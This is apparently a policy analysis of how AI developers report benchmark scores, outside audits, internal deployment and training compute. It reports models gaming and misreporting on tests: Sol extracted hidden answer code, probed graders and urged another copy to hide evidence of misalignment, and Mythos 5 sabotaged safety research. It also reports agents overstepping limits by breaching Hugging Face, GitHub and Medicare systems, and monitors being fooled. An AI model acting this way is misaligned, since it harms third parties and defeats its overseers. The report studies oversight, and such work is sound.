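LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected noise, but a developer exploits that noise when it picks the highest score. LMArena's better argument is that the gain, which it calculates at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinks towards zero as people vote on the released model.

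Developers who choose a version that happens to suit LMArena's voters would keep that advantage even if new votes were collected. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena thinks it is good that developers can use the site to find their best model. Willison replies that developers who can hide their other scores have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and that the public loses useful information about those models' quality.

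The size of the effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another that it showed about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena says the result depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show Cohere's model less often than its rivals.

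"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena publish every private score and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena's September 2025 policy introduced a public list of retired models but adopted neither recommendation, so a developer can still test many versions and release the one that scores highest.

### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the o3 it sold

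In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3, and its research chief, Mark Chen, said the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10%.

Chen had said, according to Candid.Technology, that the higher figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model work on each problem for much longer. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. On this evidence OpenAI didn't lie about the 25%, but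 a customer who bought o3 because of that figure would have been disappointed.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzle benchmarks, had tested a preview of o3 in December and announced scores of 76% and, with far more computing power, 88%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, and returned too few answers on high for a fair score. OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the released model differently, for chat and other products, and that customers could not get the preview's level of computing power. It also said the preview's training had included 75% of the benchmark's dataset.

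OpenAI gave this explanation openly, but about four months after the scores came out. A buyer comparing models in January 2025 could not have known that the preview would never go on sale.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark Epoch used in its test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. Epoch still published a score that embarrassed its funder, so a financial tie doesn't always silence a tester. But one example counts for little against the false readings in Gujarat, and other people could have questioned Epoch's score if it had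 been too generous.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, scoring 99.9%. This ARC Prize benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages its memory.

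ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
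|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness made a difference of 36 points. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness.

OpenAI had argued for this kind of change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves when the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The argument is good because OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products, so a test that erases the model's memory will underestimate what it can do in practice.

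According to ARC Prize, the adapter harness measures how well Astra performs with its developer's own tools, while the standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter was therefore correct, but many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

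The harness, the software around the model, could distort comparisons between companies even more. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with the model's current score of 30.16%. If this vendor's claim about its own product is roughly right, most of the apparent gap between Astra at 99.9% and Opus 5 at 30% came from the harnesses.

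ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, with labels. The correction was quick and sensible, but it came after the higher number had spread.

### Changes on launch day

Other figures in OpenAI's announcement changed within hours. Forlini compared archived copies of the web page and found these differences, among others:

- Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%.
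- The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%.
- Sol's score on a test of cyberattack skills went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered reversing this, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.
- Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates. The changes didn't all favour Astra, which supports that account. But noise of a few points is a serious problem for a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which it could turn into 2% or 7%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

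OpenAI had earlier changed its ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% on the live page. It may simply have replaced one result with the best of six, since ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI disclosed on the page that scores were the maximum at any effort level, but this rule has the same effect, on a smaller scale, as choosing among private versions on LMArena.

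Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model and the test settings are often still changing just before a launch. He would like companies to report what they changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. This would take little effort and would have let readers judge most of the revisions for themselves.

### Is it only a difference of method?

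A developer could fairly object that hardly any of these gaps shows a false report. OpenAI and the outside testers used different software, amounts of computing power and sets of problems, and it isn't obvious that the testers' choices were better. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI had good reasons to think the testers' choices were worse.

Even a tester with no commercial stake can get very different results from the same set of runs. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated repeatedly. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would test its work. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had tested on the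 same harness, and its time horizon estimate depended on how it scored those attempts.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. A developer could publish the lower figure to reassure a regulator or the higher one to impress investors, and it could defend either choice. A failed shortcut to the answer isn't the work METR asked for, but being able to break into the test also shows some ability.

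METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared with it. METR's conclusion therefore relied to some extent on OpenAI's own reports.

METR's example is also the best reply to the objection. Different methods can explain a gap without excusing a developer that publishes one number and omits the method. A reasonable test is whether readers would have reached a different conclusion if they had known the settings. Forlini found that Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, which would hardly have changed anyone's conclusion. But a reader who knew that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses would have drawn a different conclusion about how fast the models were improving.

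The objection does expose a limit of these checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether they support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply different methods to the same claim. Epoch and ARC Prize mostly did robustness assessments. They could show that a score didn't hold up under other conditions, but without the complete logs they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had accurately reported its own runs. With those logs, an auditor could have counted how many times OpenAI ran the hallucination test and checked whether it picked the 2% from several results.

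### Corrections without a comparison

The checks led to corrections of wrong or confusing numbers. LMArena ranked the downloadable Llama 4, ARC Prize separated its two harnesses, and OpenAI explained what had happened to o3. These corrections don't show that outside checks make developers report more accurately.

All the large developers appear on the same leaderboards, so there is no unchecked group to compare them with. Outsiders also tend to check most closely the results that get the most attention.

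There is weak evidence that misreporting has moved from one part of public evaluation results to another. In 2025 the main disputes were about which model had taken the test, and LMArena updated its rules on scores from before a model's release. In 2026 the disputes were more often about the harness and the settings, which those rules don't control. Developers may have moved to the choices that remained open, or the disputes may have changed because harnesses matter more now that benchmarks test models on long tasks instead of single questions. There are too few cases to tell which explanation is right.

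### How system cards describe outside tests

A system card that mentions outside testing should state who did it, what they could see and who approved the text. Most reports leave out some of this. Of the 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 that Staufer and colleagues scored, 12 gave some information about the evaluators' expertise and only 3 about their background. Thirteen gave no information about the access, time or money the evaluators had, and 17 gave none about how they were chosen or paid.

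Outside testers did no better on that last point. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI institute scored zero. Scores also varied within Google, whose four documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 out of 2, so the company evidently knew how to write fuller reports than some of those it published.

METR has since become more explicit about its access and OpenAI's review of its reports. Its post on Sol lists what OpenAI gave it, including the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. The post opens with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same warning. OpenAI describes the process as a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

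METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the report only for confidential material, and that METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers can't tell from a favourable report whether the developer would have allowed an unfavourable one.

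It is hard to say whether system cards improved across 2025 and 2026, because there appears to be no study that scores the same features in both years. The cards did get longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 in the one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yet average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index have fallen. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports' coverage of chemical and biological risks with the STREAM reporting standard and called for more transparency where reporting was still limited.

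*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, is the most detailed outside reading of a 2026 system card. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because these depended on in-house software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing certain details about test questions that leaked into the training data, though it still disclosed more about such leaks than OpenAI or Google did.

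Simula also reports that Anthropic added a background safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. There may be good security reasons for this, but a customer could get worse results than the system card describes without knowing why, and an outsider repeating a test might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated.

### Why alignment results deserve less trust

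An alignment assessment tests whether a model tries to do what its developer and users intend. These assessments are probably less reliable than tests of ability, and developers don't always say so.

Simula's main complaint about Anthropic's card is that it disclosed a test result quietly, under a reassuring headline. In the test, run by the UK institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to evaluate its own behaviour. Simula says OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contains comparable declines. A reader would still want the underlying rates, because seven times a very small number may also be small.

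OpenAI was more confident in its launch post for Astra, which it called "our most aligned model". It also described a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. In the sentence with these figures, OpenAI says that Sol was running without production safeguards but doesn't say whether Astra was.

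The 0% result is stronger evidence the more times OpenAI ran the test. If it saw no violations in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at that rate a model might exceed its scope 30,000 times in a million tasks. OpenAI also designed the test around an incident it already knew about, so a good result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

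METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because a developer that notices and reports cheating would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But METR says it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection, a problem that more runs wouldn't solve. There were already signs of this with Sol. OpenAI's internal incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR saw the model reasoning about its test environment.

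Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is well behaved and a 20% chance that it behaves well only when it suspects a test. If both kinds of model would score 0% for violations, a score of 0% gives her no reason to change those estimates, even if it is accurate.

METR's reassurance about Sol has a related weakness. The misbehaviour OpenAI caught doesn't show how much it missed, and subtler kinds are presumably easier to miss. METR did not try to settle this, and concentrated on what Sol could do because it thinks limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. METR argues that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out whether a model is hiding its misbehaviour, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

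## Internal deployment: what is disclosed and what outsiders have checked

Epoch, ARC Prize and LMArena's voters mostly judged models that were already public or soon would be. Developers also work, sometimes for months, with models that nobody outside the company has seen. If audits make test results harder to falsify, misreporting is most likely to shift to internal use.

Customers can't check a developer's published scores against a model that only its staff use. They could do this with Llama 4, because when Meta published the score of one version but released another, anyone could download the released version and compare its performance with the published score. Most outside tests also take place around a release, so outsiders may never test a model that the company doesn't release. Only the developer knows who uses such a model, how long it works without supervision and what has gone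 wrong.

Even an honest developer has some freedom in deciding what counts as internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that earlier research usually counted only models that the developer keeps to itself. They prefer to count any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code, even if customers can also buy it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines "internal deployment" as employees using a model for practical work, and places training and testing in an earlier "research" stage. Under OpenAI's definitions, a report on internal deployment could leave out a model's escape during a test without stating anything false.

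### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the two laws cover internal use in nearly identical words. A developer's published framework must explain how it assesses and limits the risk of a catastrophe from its own use of its models. The developer must also review whether its safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively in-house.

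SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send summaries of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but legislators dropped this requirement after fierce opposition from companies. Transformer reports that a single AI Science Advisor reviews the summaries. Six developers would file only 24 a year, so the volume is probably manageable, but the advisor has no logs to compare them with.

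The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain. Suppose one developer writes that its agents worked unattended for up to 30 hours and that human experts reviewed 60% of the changes to its training code, while another writes only that risk from internal use "remains low". Both have filed a report, but only the first has given figures that somebody could later prove wrong. California's Attorney General can sue over a false statement, so developers have a reason to prefer the second kind of summary.

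New York could do better, because its Department of Financial Services will be able to issue regulations, which might list what developers must report. Charnock and colleagues offer a possible list. Besides the figures on autonomy and human review, they would ask what share of the computing used to run models in-house goes to internally deployed ones, roughly how many employees have access to them, and how the developer tried to defeat its own safeguards. They suggest giving the public a general summary and the regulator the sensitive details.

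### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest outside check of internal use so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window was 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report in May. It had four steps:

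1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI in-house and how fast its models were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

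METR assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases, so it could cover a model that a company had no plans to sell. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence, including six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies said about their own use of agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't protect it against a serious effort to shut it down.

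The procedure had most of what an audit needs, but it lacked a stated standard. METR was answering its own question about risk, so it didn't have to check whether each company's public statements about internal use were true. If a company had published a misleading account of its monitoring, METR might have had no particular reason to mention it.

METR also had to take some facts on trust. Its confidence in monitoring, for example, rested partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. It had better evidence at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent three weeks testing the monitoring systems from the inside and disabled or fooled some of them. No one did the same at the other three companies for this report, and no second team repeated any of the work to check it.

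### How the terms affected what the public could learn

METR is unusually open about the report's weaknesses, most of which come from concessions it had to make to get the companies to take part.

Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that approval, so a company could apparently read what METR had found and then withdraw. If five companies joined and the one with a serious problem left, the public would get a report on four companies and never learn that there had been a fifth. Because a company can prevent publication after it has seen the finding, the check gives it little reason to behave better beforehand. The four named companies all stayed, but METR would have known while it was writing that they could leave.

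The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. This made it harder for anyone to act on the problems METR found, though METR could still detect them. If METR writes that one of four companies had a weak monitoring system, customers and regulators don't know which one to press, and an employee who knows that her company's account was false may not recognise that account in the report. METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It says the companies also removed a number of interesting details that it didn't flag.

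METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author would often do that anyway. It would bias the report only if equally weak flattering claims stayed in, which readers can't check. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That spared the worst of them some embarrassment, which is a large part of the penalty in a field where fines are small.

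METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced these choices. There is no sign that METR wrote anything false, and it stands by its conclusions. The more likely effect is that a misreport METR noticed would not have become public if it didn't affect METR's risk assessment.

### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR has since done several checks inside single companies, on terms that varied a good deal.

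From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. In November OpenAI said it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, a claim an auditor could test against the logs.

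*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. It was a much deeper study and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw internal benchmark scores, computing figures and staff surveys and held about 15 interviews, though Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

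| Check | What the evaluators saw | The company's power over the published text | What readers could learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact its own information but not block the report | METR noted those it thought highly relevant |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some staff | Could redact the summary | Evaluators could not independently disclose them |
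| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto | METR said there were none |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and interviews | Could redact any non-public information | METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them |

Deeper access seems to come with heavier redaction. Anthropic removed nothing from the review based on a single document, but in the study based on 11 weeks of internal data, it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Four checks are too few to establish a pattern, but one would make sense, because a report that draws on more confidential information gives the developer more to redact.

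The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the November study revealed three unreleased models to the public, whose training Anthropic had finished between July and October. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. thezvi says an earlier estimate, without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. That is within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so adding the new models didn't change the estimate much, but it made the acceleration harder to dismiss as a single jump.

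In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but disagreed with the company about whether those models had crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR thought they might plausibly have done so by then. This is the closest any outside check has come to correcting a developer's report on internal use. It isn't evidence of a false statement, since METR says much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic has several plausible interpretations. Readers can't judge for themselves because the evidence is mostly redacted.

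Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

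METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but as of December no second report appears to have come out. METR's most recent broad publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers only public models. Staffing may be part of the reason, since METR's chief executive has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. For now, the only cross-company snapshot is from early 2026, with no other to compare it with.

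### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Several developers' agents broke into or interfered with outside systems in 2026, usually while the company was testing them or using them for research. These incidents are useful evidence about disclosure because someone other than the developer can confirm at least some of the dates in each case.

The Hugging Face dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from Transformer, which also describes the GitHub incident. The date of Anthropic's disclosure comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come mostly from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

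| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer disclosed it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model and GitHub | Mid-May or earlier | Unknown | About 20 July | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models and three outside organisations | From April | Months later, when it reviewed its records | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency concerned | Australia's prime minister, in late September |
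| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | About 21 July | Hugging Face reported the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI then identified its own agents as the likely cause |

No auditor discovered any of the four cases. Two came out because the developer chose to publish them, one because the victim noticed, and one because a government announced it. Anthropic's disclosure came about nine days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face, and that statement may have prompted it.

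The Medicare case shows why a single figure for delay can mislead. Newspapers reported that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, but that figure apparently combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the delay was 83 days. For the first 54 days, as far as the documents show, OpenAI's security team hadn't recorded the incident, which it found in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Another 29 days passed before OpenAI sent the email, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The first period was a failure to detect the breach and the second was late disclosure, so an audit might shorten one without affecting the other.

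The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after it arrived.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents. The Medicare breach wasn't among them, although the company had known about it for a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, which may explain the omission. Two days later, an official at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so OpenAI's public silence in those last days may have suited the agency too. OpenAI's slowness in telling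 the agency is harder to excuse, and the prime minister said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that its protocols weren't good enough.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement in the Hugging Face breach about a day after finding out, compared with 29 days for the Medicare incident. Hugging Face had already announced the breach by then, so the public was waiting for an explanation, whereas Services Australia seems not to have known that anything had happened. If developers disclose faster when somebody else already knows, incidents that nobody else notices will tend to be disclosed late or never. Two cases can't establish this pattern, and the Hugging Face breach was also much bigger and more urgent.

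There was little legal pressure to make either disclosure, since even the Hugging Face breach seemingly fell outside all three states' reporting duties, as Transformer notes. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Outside checks have also added incidents to the record. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some were already in system cards, some came from METR's own tests, and others had been reported to METR privately by companies. A company may tell a trusted outsider about an incident that it wouldn't announce itself, particularly if it can stay anonymous.

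### Is this displacement?

Developers disclosed the incidents late or after prompting, in a channel that outsiders barely audit. This would be displacement only if audits of other channels caused it, which the timing makes unlikely. The four incidents happened between April and July 2026, before the White House accord in September, the arrival of METR's embedded team at Anthropic in October, and the first audits required by law, which are due in 2028. Outsiders were already checking test results before April, but they had been doing so for years. A developer might have become more secretive because it expected audits, though nothing in the incidents suggests this.

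Simpler explanations fit at least as well. OpenAI disclosed late partly because it didn't know what its agents had done. Internal use has also grown enormously, which alone would produce more late disclosures. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write code internally with AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep models and facts to themselves. A developer that describes its internal models may reveal a new training run or a research method to its competitors. A developer may also keep a model in-house because it isn't safe to sell, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither withholding such details nor keeping a model in-house is misreporting. If stricter checks on releases led a company to use its best model internally for longer, the risk would move to internal use, but no report would be false unless the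 company misdescribed what it was doing.

Charnock and colleagues mention a less innocent motive: admitting to high autonomy or little human oversight could attract public and regulatory scrutiny. Audits of test results could strengthen this motive. If an auditor has just made a developer admit that its model is more dangerous than it had claimed, the developer has more to lose by admitting that the model also works unsupervised.

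Commercial secrecy and displacement should leave different traces, so researchers could in principle tell them apart:

- A company that fears its competitors should withhold facts from the public but share them with a regulator or auditor who will keep them secret. A company that is hiding risk should mislead the regulator too. Anthropic's dealings with METR look more like commercial secrecy, since it showed METR a great deal and then redacted it.
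- Commercial secrecy should mostly affect facts that would help a rival, such as training methods. Displacement should mostly affect facts that make a model look dangerous, even when they are useless to a rival, such as the number of times agents left their test environment.
- Commercial secrecy has no particular reason to increase when an audit of another channel begins, whereas displacement does.

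The last comparison would need a second group of developers and an independent count. Illinois's audits won't cover incident reports, so researchers could look for displacement there. Suppose they sample internal logs and find that developers who will need an audit left 20% of serious incidents out of their reports to the state in 2027 and 35% in 2028, while the share for developers too small to need one rose from 20% to 30%. About 5 points of the 15-point rise could then be displacement, and the other 10 would come from something that affected both groups, such as heavier use of agents. This would be rough evidence, because small developers differ from large ones in many ways.

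Nobody could do the calculation today. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Until developers have to report specific figures about internal use, even an auditor with full access to the logs would often have no claim to check.

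## Training compute: how it is counted and how the count can be checked

A report of training compute contains a figure that an auditor could check, unlike most accounts of internal use. An undercount can also put a developer below a compute threshold and exempt it from many of the other reports it would have to file.

### What a low count is worth

A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and its statute, which CounselStack reproduces, covers developers who intend to use that much compute as well as those who already have. New York's definition also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IRMI.

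Newcomers close to a threshold have the most to gain from a low count, but an established company might also use a low count to avoid publishing a risk report on a particular model. A low count is less certain to help in Europe, because the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, lists two main compliance concerns: a developer might under-report its compute, or might not declare a training run at all. These are warnings about incentives, not evidence that any developer has filed a false count.

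### Two ways to count

A developer can calculate compute from the model or from the hardware.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through a model takes about two operations for each parameter, the parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. In training, a second pass works out how to adjust them, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

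training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula is a good approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ using a much more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters should go into the formula.

The hardware calculation doesn't require any knowledge of the model:

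training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish, so language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%. Peak speed is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumes the wrong format could get the compute estimate wrong by a factor of two.

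A hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters and is initially trained on 30 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. This takes another 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10²⁶ and puts the model above the threshold.

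Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute budget for its R1 model on training after the initial run. If one team handles the initial training and another the reinforcement learning, whoever writes the report could easily leave out the reinforcement learning compute by mistake. A developer could also leave it out on purpose, and the reported total would be the same.

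### What each law counts

California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The 1.8 × 10²⁵ in the example therefore clearly counts. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines are much more detailed but not legally binding.

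| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into a smaller one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
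| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and attacks on the model's safeguards | Need not count | Not mentioned |

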